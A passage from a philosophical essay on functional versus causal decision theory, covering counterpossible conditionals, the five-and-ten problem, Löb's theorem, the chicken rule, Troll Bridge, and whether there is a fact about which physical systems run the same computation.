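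This is the best answer to the charge of circularity, since it appeals to standards that the causal agent already accepts. But it only shows that, before the predictor arrives, she has reason to want to be a one-boxer. Yudkowsky and Soares think a theory that advises its followers to abandon it can't be the right account of rationality. They report that James Joyce, a leading defender of CDT, disagrees and accepts that a rational agent's plans and later choices can conflict.

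### Better options or better choices

Schwarz denies that followers of FDT do better. Suppose both boxes are transparent. Whether the agent sees the million or an empty box, taking both gets her $1,000 more than taking one, so the causal agent does better with the options she has. Followers of FDT take one box even when they can see that it is full, and they end up richer because they are usually offered better options.

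In a blackmail case from Yudkowsky and Soares, a blackmailer can threaten to release information that would cost her victim $1,000,000 unless the victim pays $1,000. She sends the threat only if she predicts that the victim will pay. Suppose she wrongly expects payment from 9 in every 10,000 people who would refuse. Then 10,000 people who would pay all receive the threat and lose $10,000,000 in total. Of 10,000 people who would refuse, nine receive it and lose $9,000,000 in total. FDT therefore recommends refusing, even after the threat has arrived. It would recommend paying if the blackmailer made more than ten such mistakes in 10,000.

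Schwarz considers this advice insane. The nine people who receive the letter can each save $999,000 by paying, and it doesn't help them that people like them are seldom blackmailed. Yudkowsky and Soares average over everyone who might have received a letter, while Schwarz looks only at those who did. Neither calculation contains a mistake, but we can't use either one to decide which group to average over.

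Yudkowsky and Soares limit their claim to "fair" problems, in which the outcome depends only on what the agent does or would do in that problem. A predictor who punished people for following FDT would be unfair, they say, but Newcomb's predictor cares only whether you take one box, not why. Schwarz asks what "depends" means here. A causal theorist will say that the outcome also depends on what is already in the opaque box, which the agent can't control, so Newcomb's problem isn't fair either. He finds no neutral standard by which FDT always does best.

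In 2009, a commenter on *Ingredients of Timeless Decision Theory* had already raised a problem about which cases count as fair. The commenter imagined choosing a program to play a prisoner's dilemma against programs that run TDT. Mutual cooperation gives each player 5, mutual defection gives each player 1, and a lone defector gets 6 while the other player gets 0. The opponents assign equal probability to facing TDT or CDT. Their expected payoff is 2.5 from cooperating and 1 from defecting, so they cooperate. A CDT program defects and gets 6, but a TDT program would get only 5. Yudkowsky answered that the case falls outside the class of problems he had in mind, because the opponents respond to how the program's decision depends on theirs, not just to what it decides. This answer is consistent with his original claim, but it shows how carefully he has to define the problems on which TDT wins.

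Defenders do have a case in which CDT seems to fail by its own standards. The woman in Damascus values her survival at $1,000,000. For $1, someone offers her a truly random coin that even Death can't predict. Using it to decide where to go would give her a 50% chance of living. According to Yudkowsky and Soares, a causal agent turns it down because she imagines changing her destination while Death's stays fixed, and so thinks she already has at least a 50% chance of survival. Nobody is rewarding irrationality here, and she refuses a bargain whose benefit she can predict. Schwarz doesn't accept that CDT, properly spelled out, goes wrong in such cases.

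Schwarz offers a case against FDT. A man knows that having children would make him miserable, but he would rather be miserable than not exist. He has reason to think that his father faced the same choice and followed FDT. If FDT advised against having children, he might never have been born, so FDT tells him to have them. FDT's followers then lead worse lives than agents who follow causal decision theory in the same position. A commenter on Schwarz's post objected that if every ancestor faced the same choice and reasoned the same way, the chain has no beginning. Schwarz replied that he had only supposed a significant probability that the son wouldn't exist, which doesn't require a perfect match between the generations.

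He grants that purely selfish followers of FDT often do better on average than purely selfish causal agents. But he thinks we should judge a theory by how well its followers do in a wide range of problems, regardless of how they came to face those problems. He admits that he can't prove his test is the better one.

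## What would follow if a computation had a different output

An agent who follows TDT or FDT compares her options by supposing, for each one, that her program outputs it. But a deterministic program has only one output for a given input, so all but one of these suppositions are mathematically impossible. Philosophers call a conditional that starts from an impossible supposition a counterpossible. A realist about logical causality needs some counterpossibles to be true and others false, because otherwise there would be no fact about what depends on the program's output.

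### Why the standard account makes them all true

The philosophers Robert Stalnaker and David Lewis developed the standard account of counterfactuals. On their view, "if A were so, C would be so" is true when C holds in the possible worlds most like ours among those where A holds. *A causal modeling perspective on decision theory* (2026) explains that surgery on a variable in a causal model gives Lewis's closest world.

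If A is impossible, it holds in no possible world. There is then no closest world where A holds and C fails, so the conditional is true whatever C is. *Stratified Counterpossible Logic* (Huang and Wen, 2026) gives the example of Thomas Hobbes squaring the circle, which is impossible. On the standard account, it is true that if he had done it, we would have been surprised. It is also true that if he had done it, sick children in Afghanistan would have been cured.

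Some philosophers accept this result. According to Huang and Wen, Timothy Williamson defends it because it keeps the logic strong. But it doesn't help someone make a decision. If an agent's program in fact takes one box, she would have to accept that, if it took two, the opaque box would be both empty and full. *Contaminated Worlds Theory*, a blog essay, quotes Schwarz as adding that the box would contain a round square.

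Daniel Nolan's solution was to add impossible worlds. In Huang and Wen's version, a sentence's truth value at such a world doesn't depend on the truth values of its parts, so "A" can be true there while "A or B" is false. The set of closest worlds no longer has to be empty, so a counterpossible can be false.

An account that uses impossible worlds has to specify which of them are closest. Nolan proposed that every possible world is closer to ours than any impossible one. This leaves ordinary counterfactuals unchanged, but doesn't rank the impossible worlds against each other. Huang and Wen further distinguish between kinds of impossible supposition. They keep classical logic for suppositions like "gold has atomic number 50", so that we can still conclude that gold would be a metal, and suspend it only for outright contradictions. For a contradictory supposition, though, their basic system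 requires only that the supposition hold in whichever worlds the model selects, and doesn't specify which worlds to select.

In the twin case, what the twin should do depends on how we rank impossible worlds by closeness. Suppose the twins' program cooperates, and we ask what would happen if it output "defect". In one impossible world, both machines defect, which preserves the rule that the same program gives the same output on the same input. In another, this machine defects and the other still cooperates, as it actually does, although both run the same program correctly on the same input. The twin should cooperate, as FDT recommends, if the first world is closer, and defect, as CDT recommends, if the second is. We can use impossible worlds to state the disagreement between the two theories, but we need a ranking before we can use them to settle it.

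### Inferring too much from a supposition

An agent who does without a ranking and just works out what follows logically from each supposition can reach false conclusions. In the example of the numbered actions, which Yudkowsky took from Drescher, the agent knows that she always chooses the best option, so she infers that action 6 would be worth at least 7 if she chose it, when it is really worth 6. In his reply to *Timeless Decision Theory and Meta-Circular Decision Theory*, Drescher explained that he had meant the example to show that anyone who uses a counterfactual has to specify what to hold fixed, and that different choices produce different kinds of counterfactual. The agent went wrong by holding fixed her habit of choosing the best option. If she holds the payoffs fixed instead, she gets the right value, and surgery on her output node amounts to doing this.

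### The five-and-ten problem

Drescher's agent at least ends up with a contradiction that she might notice. Demski and Garrabrant (2019), in *Embedded Agency*, describe a program that makes the wrong choice on the basis of a valid proof. It can take a $5 bill or a $10 bill and cares only about money. It has access to its own source code and to the code of its small universe, which pays $5 if the program outputs 5 and $10 if it outputs 10. The program spends some time looking for a proof of a sentence of this form:

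(output = 5 → payoff = x) and (output = 10 → payoff = y)

Here x and y can each be 0, 5 or 10. If the program finds a proof in which x is greater than y, it takes the $5. Otherwise it takes the $10.

You would expect it to find no such proof. But if it searches for long enough, it always takes the $5. The reason is a theorem that Martin Löb published in 1955. Suppose a formal system can prove that if there is a proof of P, then P is true. Löb showed that the system can then prove P itself. In symbols, with □ for "it is provable that":

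□(□P → P) → □P

Now let P be the sentence "if the output is 5, the payoff is 5, and if the output is 10, the payoff is 0". The argument goes like this:

1. Suppose there is a proof of P.
2. The program eventually finds it and, since 5 is greater than 0, outputs 5.
3. The universe pays $5, so the first half of P is true.
4. The program doesn't output 10. In logic, a conditional with the arrow → counts as true whenever its first part is false, so the second half of P is true as well.
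5. So if there is a proof of P, then P is true.
6. Anyone with the two pieces of code can prove step 5, and so can the program's own formal system. By Löb's theorem, the system can therefore prove P.
7. The program finds that proof and takes the $5.

Demski and Garrabrant call this a spurious proof. The program has made no logical mistake, and "if the output is 10, the payoff is 0" is true as a material conditional, but a chooser needs to know what the payoff would be if the output were 10.

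They admit they rigged the example slightly by making $10 the default. A program that looked for any proof about its payoffs, starting with the shortest, would take the $10. But spurious proofs can be short too, and they don't get much longer when the universe becomes harder to predict, while genuine proofs do.

Conditional probabilities don't solve the problem either. The probability of a payoff given an act is the probability of both together divided by the probability of the act. If the agent is certain that she won't perform the act, this is 0/0. She could allow for a small chance of a hardware fault, but then her answer may reflect the effects of the fault rather than those of the act. Suppose she almost always takes the left-hand path, and would go right only if a cosmic ray damaged her circuits. Given that she goes right, she should expect other trouble from the damage. If she goes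 left for this reason, she has learned nothing about the right-hand path itself.

Logical inductors have a similar weakness. *Two Major Obstacles for Logical Inductor Decision Theory* describes a trader that bets on what will happen if the agent takes an action that the agent won't take. These bets never count, because their condition is false, so the trader can make the action look bad without losing anything and do the same in the next round.

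The five-and-ten problem gives realists some support. Nearly everyone agrees that the program would get $10 if it took the $10, and a program that concludes otherwise ends up $5 poorer, so this counterfactual seems to have a right answer. Demski and Garrabrant suggest that the answer seems obvious because we are looking from outside. We have already separated the agent from the rest of the universe, so we can imagine putting a different program in its place. The program can't start from that separation, because the universe it reasons about already contains it. They consider the possibility that there are no correct counterfactuals, but they don't think calling counterfactuals subjective would remove the puzzle, since people manage to take the $10 and nobody can explain exactly how.

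### Searching for proofs, and the chicken rule

*Toward Idealized Decision Theory* (Soares and Fallenstein, 2014) examines a version of UDT that relies on proof search. The procedure goes through the possible outcomes from best to worst. For each outcome, it checks for every action whether the standard axioms of arithmetic prove that the outcome follows if the agent's program outputs that action. It returns the first action for which there is a proof. Soares and Fallenstein also prepared a shorter account for a 2015 conference, *Two Attempts to Formalize Counterpossible Reasoning in Deterministic Settings*.

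In Soares and Fallenstein's version of the twin case, a lone defector gets 3, two cooperators get 2 each, two defectors get 1 each, and a lone cooperator gets 0. The procedure finds no proof that either action leads to 3. It then finds a proof that cooperating leads to 2, so it cooperates. Nobody has to draw a logical graph or point out the copy, because the proof makes both unnecessary. No computer could run the procedure, which requires knowing in every case whether a proof exists, but Soares and Fallenstein intend it only as a definition of the best choice.

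Provability is a seriously flawed definition of what would follow if a computation had a different output. Suppose that three actions, High, Medium and Low, are worth 3, 2 and 1, and that the agent is a program that always outputs Low. Arithmetic proves that this program doesn't output Medium. It therefore proves that if the program outputs Medium, the payoff is 3, because anything follows from a falsehood. A procedure that looks for the action with the highest provable payoff will name Medium as the best action if it considers Medium before High.

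Tsvi Benson-Tilsen showed that the flaw disappears when the procedure evaluates itself. Suppose arithmetic proved that the procedure would never take some action. Arithmetic would then also prove that this action leads to the best outcome, so the procedure would have to take either that action or another that provably leads to the best outcome. If arithmetic is consistent, the procedure can't take the first, because doing so would contradict the proof. So either the procedure really gets the best outcome, or there is no action it provably avoids and all the proofs it finds are genuine.

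Soares and Fallenstein weren't satisfied, because a good account of counterfactuals should also work for other people's programs. They concluded that nobody yet had a formal method of evaluating counterpossibles suitable for decision theory. They asked which laws of logic a program would break by giving a different output, and what else would change. They thought it unclear whether such questions have a meaning. But in a footnote they gave an example that favors realism. Most computer scientists believe that P ≠ NP, which means roughly that some problems are hard to solve even though their solutions are easy to check. If it turned out that P = NP, the encryption that protects the internet would fail. This conditional would still seem right after someone had proved that P ≠ NP.

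The most developed repair turns Benson-Tilsen's observation into a rule, called the chicken rule, that an agent must immediately take any action it proves it won't take. A consistent agent that follows this rule can't prove what it will do, which blocks spurious proofs like the one in the five-and-ten problem.

*Troll Bridge*, a post that credits its results to Sam Eisenstat, describes a case where the repair fails. An agent gains 10 if she crosses a bridge and nothing if she takes another route. When the chicken rule doesn't apply, she takes the action with the higher expected value. If the chicken rule makes her cross, a troll will blow up the bridge and she will lose 10. Suppose there were a proof that she loses 10 if she crosses. Then only the chicken rule could make her cross, so the troll would blow up the bridge and she really would lose 10 by crossing. By Löb's theorem, there is such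 a proof. She finds it, becomes certain that the bridge would explode if she crossed, and takes the other route.

She would stay away even if the explosion lost her only a millionth of a point, and no matter how unlikely she thought the chicken rule was to apply. Making her cross at random now and then doesn't help, because the troll can treat that as a dumb reason too. A logical inductor might cross safely for a long time, gaining 10 points each time, until it found the proof and stopped.

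One commenter thought that a purely proof-based agent in this position would be reasoning quite sanely. The original poster didn't find the reasoning obviously insane, but compared it with chess. A chess player can't judge a move to be crazy until she has worked out its consequences, and while she does that she mustn't assume that she was crazy to make it. As in Drescher's lesson, she has to keep the position on the board fixed and give up an assumption about herself. Without the chicken rule, though, the much more common spurious proofs return. The post leaves a choice between finding a full account of logical counterfactuals and accepting that Troll Bridge is too hard.

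### A sum with a different answer

All of these methods treat "what would follow" as a question of what is provable. But if a supposition is impossible, we also have to decide which truths to give up. Yudkowsky and Soares compare a program with a different output to a world in which 6288 + 1048 isn't 7336. *Contaminated Worlds Theory* lists five ways to understand that supposition. The right-hand column below shows how each one affects a neighboring sum, 6289 + 1047, which also equals 7336 in ordinary arithmetic.

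| What is different | 6289 + 1047 |
|---|---|
| Only this one fact, with every other rule of arithmetic still in force | Anything at all |
| Addition gives another result for this pair of numbers only | 7336 |
| The plus sign stands for subtraction | 5242 |
| The numeral "1048" names some other number | 7336 |
| Numbers to the right of the equals sign are in base 16 | 1CA8 |

The first row is the literal reading of the supposition. Subtracting 1048 and then 6288 from both sides gives 0 ≠ 0, which makes arithmetic inconsistent. In the second row, most sums stay the same, but addition is no longer associative: (6288 + 1) + 1047 is still 7336, while 6288 + (1 + 1047) is something else. The last three rows describe real possibilities, since people could have used those symbols differently without changing the quantities.

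The same ambiguity can change what an agent should do. Suppose her program takes one box, and the predictor relied on how it behaved in a slightly different problem, with $1,001 in the transparent box. She now supposes it outputs "two boxes" today. If it differs only on today's input, the prediction stays the same and she should take both boxes, but if it differs because it reasons differently, the prediction changes too and she should take one. Setting the output node doesn't specify which of these she should assume.

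Kocurek defends CDT, but argues in *Counterpossibles, Functional Decision Theory, and Artificial Agents* that FDT can usually avoid counterpossibles. "The agent's algorithm" can refer to one particular function, or to whichever function the agent happens to use. The particular function couldn't have had a different output, but she could have used a different function. This is close to Schwarz's suggestion that she suppose she is the kind of agent who chooses A. Kocurek thinks this reading produces the verdicts FDT's defenders want, and it suits most people, who have no idea which function describes their decisions. An agent needs a counterpossible only if she is certain which function she runs and that she would still run it whatever it output. He thinks this might apply to artificial agents that can read their own source code.

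For those agents, Kocurek suggests that a counterpossible involves a temporary change in what their words mean. They look for interpretations that make the supposition true, then check whether the conclusion is also true on those interpretations. This requires no impossible worlds. But as he says, people consider only a few reasonable interpretations out of a vast range. His account doesn't yet explain how they choose them.

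### Does the answer depend on the question?

People may choose what to hold fixed according to what they want to know. A cashier might ask whether her till would have overcharged a customer if 6288 + 1048 had come to more than 7336. She lets the display change and leaves the rest of arithmetic alone. A mathematician who asks whether addition would still obey its usual laws keeps the neighboring sums fixed and lets the laws fail. Philosophers who study mathematical explanation in science alter arithmetic for other purposes. The same change therefore has different consequences depending on the question. If counterpossibles always work this way, no rule can determine what lies downstream of a mathematical fact without reference to the question being asked, and the arrows leaving a logical node depend on that question too.

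A realist can reply that ordinary counterfactuals also depend on context, as *Counterfactual Analysis by Algorithmic Complexity* (2022) notes in reviewing the problems that W. V. Quine and Nelson Goodman raised. In Quine's example, we can say that if Caesar had commanded in the Korean War, he would have used the atom bomb, or that he would have used catapults. Which is true depends on whether we keep the weapons of 1950 or Caesar's knowledge of weapons. We don't conclude that counterfactuals are never true, because once the context is clear, the facts about Caesar and about weapons settle the answer, regardless of what we want it to be. In the same way, once we agree that machines running the same program must give the same output, it is true that if one twin defected, the other would too.

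This reply works against the claim that context-dependence alone rules out truth, but it does less to show that logical causality is real. Each reading of the Caesar example describes a way the world could consistently have been, since even a physically deterministic world could have had different starting conditions. A false sum, however, always leads to a contradiction if we keep enough true arithmetic. We therefore have to discard some truths, and mathematics doesn't determine which ones.

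The other reason is that CDT and FDT each supply a context. A causal theorist holds the twin's act fixed, while a follower of FDT holds fixed the match between the two machines. Given what they hold fixed, both can make true statements about what would happen. Knowing that both statements are true doesn't help the agent decide which should guide her. Kocurek doubts that any one ranking of worlds or set of arrows suits every case. He suggests that artificial agents might learn which ones bring them the most utility in typical situations, which is also how an instrumentalist would choose them.

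### Forgetting what you know

Chris Leong's *Deconfusing Logical Counterfactuals* proposes to do without impossible suppositions. Leong thinks that, strictly speaking, it makes no sense to ask what the world would be like if a function had a different output, and that the question has to be about changes to our map of the world. When an agent knows so much that only one choice is consistent with her knowledge, she should erase some of that knowledge until several choices are consistent with what remains. She can then compare these consistent situations and pick the one that turns out best.

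In the five-and-ten problem, she forgets that she always maximizes her money. All she remembers is that she takes the $5 with some probability *p* and the $10 otherwise. Her expected payoff is

5p + 10(1 − p) = 10 − 5p

which is highest when *p* is zero, so she should take the $10. She doesn't need a chicken rule or random experiments, and Löb's theorem causes no trouble because she no longer has the premises that led to the spurious proof. Leong regards the chicken rule as a trick for acting as though one had forgotten. Drescher's agent can do the same by forgetting that she always chooses the best action.

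Newcomb's problem with two transparent boxes works similarly. If the predictor is perfect and the agent can see the million, taking one box is her only consistent option. So she erases both her decision and the sight of the money. That leaves agents who see a full box, take it alone and get $1,000,000, and agents who see an empty box, take both and get $1,000. The first group does better, so Leong recommends taking one box.

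She can also erase too much. Suppose that agents who take one box then choose between $1,000 and $2,000, and agents who take both then choose between nothing and $10,000,000. If she forgets everything about how she decides, she can't attach a single value to taking one box, because some agents who take it will then choose $1,000 and others $2,000. Leong avoids this problem by comparing complete plans that cover all three decisions. This works here, but Leong gives no general rule for what to erase and describes the scheme as informal.

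This proposal supports most of what instrumentalists claim. What the agent erases depends on which problem she wants to pose, and the result describes a state of knowledge that she may only be imagining. In one of Leong's examples, a predictor knows that each of two people will choose A if told either that the other will choose A or that the other will make the same choice. One person hears the first message and the other hears the second. The first then regards the other's choice as fixed, while the second regards the two choices as linked. This strengthens the instrumentalist case, because if logical dependence were simply a relation between the two decisions, it shouldn't matter who heard which message.

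A realist can still point out that the predictor relies on ordinary facts about how each person would respond to each message, and that these facts are the same for everyone. Leong also starts from a causal model of the actual world, so the consistent alternatives aren't just invented. But these facts concern possible agents and how their surroundings respond to them, and none requires one mathematical truth to affect another.

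Leong's method also relies on information that it doesn't provide. To imagine a different choice, the agent replaces her decision function with a similar one that outputs that choice, and makes the same replacement in every process linked to it. Leong doesn't specify how similar the new function has to be. The agent also has to know in advance which other processes, such as a predictor's model or a program on another planet, count as running the original function.

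## Whether there is a fact about which systems run the same computation

An FDT agent has to know which processes run her computation. *Cheating Death in Damascus* (Levinstein and Soares, 2020) calls these the instantiations of her decision algorithm. So there needs to be a fact about whether a given machine, brain or notebook is one of them. William MacAskill argues in *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory* (2019) that there is no such fact.

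### The foreign calculator

MacAskill imagines an ordinary calculator and a foreign one that is identical except that it prints a minus sign exactly when ours doesn't. For 2 + 2, ours shows 4 and the foreign one shows −4. The foreign calculator may work out the sum and then reverse its sign, which would make its algorithm different from ours. Or it may run the same algorithm in a country where people write positive numbers with a minus sign. MacAskill thinks there are only two physical processes, and no deeper fact about which interpretation is right. If he is right, an FDT agent should take one box on one interpretation of the predictor's machine and both boxes on another.

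A commenter on the essay replied that the calculators are clearly isomorphic, meaning that a simple translation turns the states of one into those of the other. If you say "two-box" and a simulation of you says "deux boites", the difference in language doesn't matter for Newcomb's problem.

The displays also depend on each other under both interpretations. Even if the foreign calculator reverses the sign at the end, it still has to work out the sum, and anyone who sees −4 on it can tell what ours will show. In a decision problem, the outputs have physical effects. Suppose someone wires up two copies of a program so that the signal that makes one machine cooperate makes the other defect. An engineer could discover this by following the wires, without deciding what the signals mean.

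However, most accounts of physical computation match physical states to computational states. MacAskill points out that there can be many ways to match them, so his objection doesn't depend on minus signs.

### Rocks and walls

Hilary Putnam made the most extreme version of this argument in 1988. Chalmers (1996), in *Does a Rock Implement Every Finite-State Automaton?*, sets it out in detail before rejecting it. A finite-state automaton is a machine with a limited number of states and a table showing which state follows which. Putnam's example alternates between states A and B, so over seven steps it goes ABABABA.

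Putnam argues that radiation from a rock's surroundings keeps the rock from ever being in exactly the same total state twice, so each minute between 12:00 and 12:07 has its own set of physical states. If we call the states of the odd-numbered minutes "A" and those of the even-numbered minutes "B", the rock goes through ABABABA too. The same method works for any automaton without inputs. John Searle argued similarly that, under the right interpretation, his wall could be running the WordStar word processor.

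If these arguments worked, logical dependence would be almost everywhere. MacAskill gives the example of a process in the US economy that happens to match an agent's algorithm. If the agent supposed that her algorithm had a different output, she would also have to suppose that the economy was different.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computation in Physical Systems* describes Jack Copeland's objection that people construct such mappings after the fact. We have to work out what the automaton does before we know which states of the rock to call "A". A predictor therefore couldn't learn anything about an agent by watching a rock. That may be enough for an instrumentalist, but a realist needs a difference between the rock and a computer that doesn't depend on what anyone can learn from them.

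Chalmers proposes that a system implements an automaton only if its states cause one another as the automaton's table specifies. If a line of the table takes A to B, then whenever the system is in a state that corresponds to A, that state must cause it to move to one that corresponds to B. This must hold for every line, including those that are never used, so it isn't enough for the system's states to happen to follow the right sequence. The rock fails this test, since a passing cloud at 12:03 might have sent it into some other state.

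This requirement excludes less than one might hope. Chalmers shows that any object containing a reliable clock and a dial that stays where it is set implements every automaton without inputs. He considers such automata too simple to matter. Automata with inputs are harder to implement in this trivial way, but a machine with a dial and a record of its inputs implements every automaton that has the same input-output behavior. He therefore considers automata whose states have several parts, and requires each part to correspond to a separate region of the physical system. To implement one with three parts trivially, a system would have to triple in size at every step, making it about 5 × 10⁴⁷ times larger after 100 steps. Chalmers would still like to exclude systems this large in principle. He also worries that his rule about separate regions may be too strict for real computers, which move data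 around in memory.

*Counterfactuals cannot count* (Bishop 2002) defends a weaker claim than Putnam's, that over a limited period every open system implements the trace of an automaton running a program. The trace is the sequence of states the automaton actually passes through, so it contains no information about the options an agent rejects. Bishop's claim therefore does little to help someone who wants to find logical dependence in a rock.

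### The physical causes inside each machine

Chalmers's reply preserves the idea that there are facts about computation, but makes those facts depend on physical causation. Two machines run the same program only if the causal processes inside each one mirror the program's steps. Logical dependence between physical agents therefore presupposes physical causation, even when no signal passes between them. A realist can still say that the dependence itself isn't a physical effect, and that one mathematical fact can depend on another without any machine. But she can't use the twins as an example of a relation between physical things that would hold even without physical causation.

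She could try another account of computation. Some philosophers require only that the right counterfactuals hold, without mentioning causes, but those counterfactuals are still about physical states. The mechanistic account, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls it, treats a computer as a system of parts with functions to perform, much like a digestive system.

These accounts can disagree about whether two agents share a computation. Suppose a fault makes one twin print "defect" when its program should produce "cooperate". On a causal account, that twin has carried out a different computation, whereas on the mechanistic account it was supposed to carry out the same one but failed.

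A single system can also run many computations. Chalmers accepts this and says every object implements at least a trivial one-state automaton. He thinks each claim about what a system implements is objectively true or false, but we choose which description to use. Two similar people might share a broad method, such as comparing payoffs and picking the larger, but estimate the payoffs differently. If one of them imagines the broad method giving a different result, the other's choice also changes in the imagined case, but it doesn't if she imagines a change only in her own way of estimating. Knowing every computation that each of them runs wouldn't tell her which change to imagine.

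### Functions, algorithms and efficient algorithms

A mathematical function is a pairing of inputs with outputs, while an algorithm is a procedure for computing the outputs from the inputs. Chalmers describes a machine that prints zero whatever number you enter, and another that tests whether the number is prime and then prints zero either way. The two machines compute the same function by different algorithms.

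Functional decision theory can't treat two systems as logically dependent just because they compute the same function. Suppose an agent who cooperates in every prisoner's dilemma meets a machine that can only print "cooperate". They compute the same function from dilemmas to acts. If that made them logically dependent, she would have to imagine the machine defecting whenever she imagined doing so herself. She would therefore cooperate and, with the payoffs used earlier, get $1,000,000. Defecting would have earned her $1,001,000, because the machine cooperates whatever she does.

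So the two players need to share something closer to an algorithm. But algorithms can differ in small ways, such as the order in which they add up payoffs, and a theory has to specify which differences matter.

They also have to be algorithms that a physical system can finish running. Most functions have no algorithm, because we can number every possible program 1, 2, 3 and so on, but there are too many functions to number this way. Other functions have algorithms that would take too long to run. A predictor who runs the agent's algorithm needs it to be efficient, since she has to finish before the agent chooses.

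One critic in the online discussions of logical causality argues that we should speak of "computational causality" instead. In Pearl's method, the graph and its equations determine what we should expect to observe. The critic says that logical causality has no equivalent procedure for getting from a graph of mathematical statements to their truth values, or none as powerful as its advocates want. They hope to define the arrows using logical counterfactuals, whereas Pearl normally uses the arrows to define the counterfactuals. A computation has no such problem, because each step uses the results of earlier ones. For instance:

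total ← 6288 + 1048

display ← total

A programmer can pause this program after the first line, change the stored total to 7337, and let the program continue. The display will show 7337, and nobody has to imagine that arithmetic is different.

This is a well-defined notion of cause and effect, but it doesn't give the twin a reason to cooperate. Here are two ways to describe the twins' situation:

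| Shared result | Separate results |
|---|---|
| move ← program(input) | machine 1 ← program(input) |
| machine 1 ← move | machine 2 ← program(input) |
| machine 2 ← move | |

If we don't intervene, both versions always give the same outputs. But changing the value of "move" in the left version changes both machines, while changing machine 1 in the right version leaves machine 2 as it was. FDT's graph looks like the left version, but two computers doing the same work separately look more like the right one.

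The critic also objects that nobody built human beings by implementing a function. When a programmer sets out to write code that squares numbers, we can loosely say that the squaring function influenced the result. Evolution worked continuously, in changing conditions, and at no stage started from a mathematical function. A defender replies that a person's decision procedure implements a function anyway. Chalmers's test supports this reply, since it concerns how a system works now, not how it came about. But evolution left no specification showing which of the many functions a person implements is her decision function.

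### Two ways to change a policy

A defender of FDT could say that the agent should imagine changing the program itself, which both lines on the right use. *Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs* (MacDermott, Everitt and Belardinelli, 2023) shows how to represent this. In a mechanised causal graph, each ordinary variable has an extra parent, called its mechanism, which determines how the variable responds to its other parents. A decision's mechanism is the agent's policy, the rule that connects what she observes with what she does.

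In MacDermott and colleagues' version of the twin case, the two players have identical source code, which a compiler turns into a policy for each. "Changing your policy" could mean changing the physical result of compiling your copy, which affects your decision but not your twin's. The source code is then a common cause of two separate policies, and you should defect. It could also mean changing how that code compiles everywhere, which changes your twin's policy as well, so you should cooperate. MacDermott and colleagues call a graph based on this second kind of change a logical-causal model.

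MacDermott and colleagues say a causal model has to specify how to measure each variable and how to intervene on it. An engineer could make the local change by editing the compiled file on one machine. She could imitate the global change by installing the same faulty compiler on both machines, but she would be intervening on an ordinary common cause, which the agent doesn't do when deciding. Like FDT's proponents, MacDermott and colleagues accept that nobody yet knows how to learn about logical influence from data.

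In comments on MacAskill's draft, Abram Demski considers a robot playing a repeated prisoner's dilemma against an exact simulation of itself. Because the simulation does whatever the robot does, Demski suspects the robot would more easily conclude that it controls the simulation than that the two run on different computers. He concedes that the robot might reach this conclusion only because it used ordinary methods where they don't apply. An outsider who changed only one player's move would see the other player continue as before.

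### The copy on the spaceship

The robot and its simulation keep running the same computation only while they receive the same information. In the August 2009 discussion, a commenter illustrated this with a perfect simulation of your mind aboard a distant spaceship. If neither you nor the simulation receives anything from outside, you both go through identical computations, and in the commenter's terms you have faster-than-light "control" over what happens on the ship. You can both keep learning, provided every message reaches each of you at the matching point in your computations.

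Suppose you then read news that your copy hasn't seen. You can't use conclusions based on that news to influence the ship, because your copy can't draw them. If the news persuades you to turn left, your copy doesn't turn left as a result. Logical dependence therefore can't carry a message, which keeps it compatible with physics but makes it unlike most causes we know. If you sent the ship a radio signal instead, the people aboard could learn something that only you knew.

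You can still choose a rule that covers both situations, such as "turn left if the news is good". Your copy shares the rule even if it hasn't read the news. To choose such a rule, you have to separate the thinking you share with your copy from the thinking you don't. Someone replying in the same discussion accepted that deciding which computations resemble yours is a logical problem that causal graphs don't solve.

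### Dependence in degrees

People rarely share all their information, let alone an exact algorithm. MacAskill points out that a predictor needn't run anything like your algorithm. She might know only that Scots tend to take one box and the English tend to take two. Some commenters accepted FDT recommending two boxes in that case, since your reasoning doesn't affect your nationality.

Demski suggested that the dependence might instead be partial. Suppose you are Scottish and inclined to take both boxes, partly because of a fairy tale that 10% of Scots heard as children. If you imagine deciding differently, perhaps you should imagine the other Scots who heard it deciding differently too.

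Even a weak connection could matter. If taking one box raises the chance that the opaque box is full by *d*, it gains you *d* × $1,000,000 on average and costs you $1,000, so it is worth doing whenever *d* is greater than 0.001. Suppose the predictor fills a Scot's box with a probability equal to the proportion of Scots who take one box, and everyone who heard the fairy tale would switch from two boxes to one. Then *d* is 0.1, and taking one box is worth $99,000 more than taking both. But if she fills every Scot's box when most Scots take one box, the switch matters only if it changes the majority, and Demski allows that it might not.

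Degrees of dependence also help answer another of MacAskill's objections. He imagines a simple physical process, such as a lesion, that gradually comes to resemble a predictor. At some point a tiny physical change would make FDT switch from two boxes to one, which he finds implausible. Commenters replied that any rule for picking the best option has switching points. If one hotel slowly raises its price, at some point you should book the other. This is a good answer if *d* rises gradually past 0.001. But if two systems either run the same algorithm or don't, *d* jumps, and MacAskill's objection still applies.

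There is no agreed way to measure these degrees, though one idea is to compare how much proof structure two computations share. The 10% in Demski's example comes from assuming that everyone who heard the story reasons in the relevant way, which is the kind of fact MacAskill disputes.

Demski thinks we already need facts about which computations are running, because he believes they determine whether an organism is suffering. This won't persuade someone who rejects computational theories of the mind. He also suggests that logical counterfactuals could be subjective, as probabilities already are for many decision theorists, although he admits that adding indeterminacy is a drawback. An instrumentalist can easily accept that suggestion, but a realist can't, because whether two agents' choices depend on each other would then vary with who was describing them.

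## Whether logical dependence has a direction

Even if we agreed on which machines run an agent's computation, we would still need to know which facts depend on which. Rain depends on the season, but not the other way round. Unless logical dependence has a similar asymmetry, we have no reason to call it causal.

Implication doesn't give logical dependence a direction, because every conditional is equivalent to its contrapositive, which swaps and negates its two parts. For example, "if the program outputs 'one box', the opaque box is full" is equivalent to "if the opaque box isn't full, the program doesn't output 'one box'". Yudkowsky accepted this point in a 2010 discussion with Drescher, writing that logical reasoning lacks the directionality of causation, since it has "no preferred form" among "if not A, then B", "if not B, then A" and "A or B".

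An FDT agent needs a direction because surgery changes only what lies downstream of her output. *Operationalizing FDT*, a recent post on LessWrong, also uses the direction to decide what the agent should forget. An agent can observe the logical effects of an act before performing it, though not the physical ones. When both boxes in Newcomb's problem are transparent, for instance, she sees the money before she chooses. The post therefore has her forget whatever she has observed downstream of her output, cut the links into the output from upstream, and then set the output. If the arrow ran from the box to her output, she would remember that the box was full and gain $1,000 by taking both.

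### A choice that seems to change π

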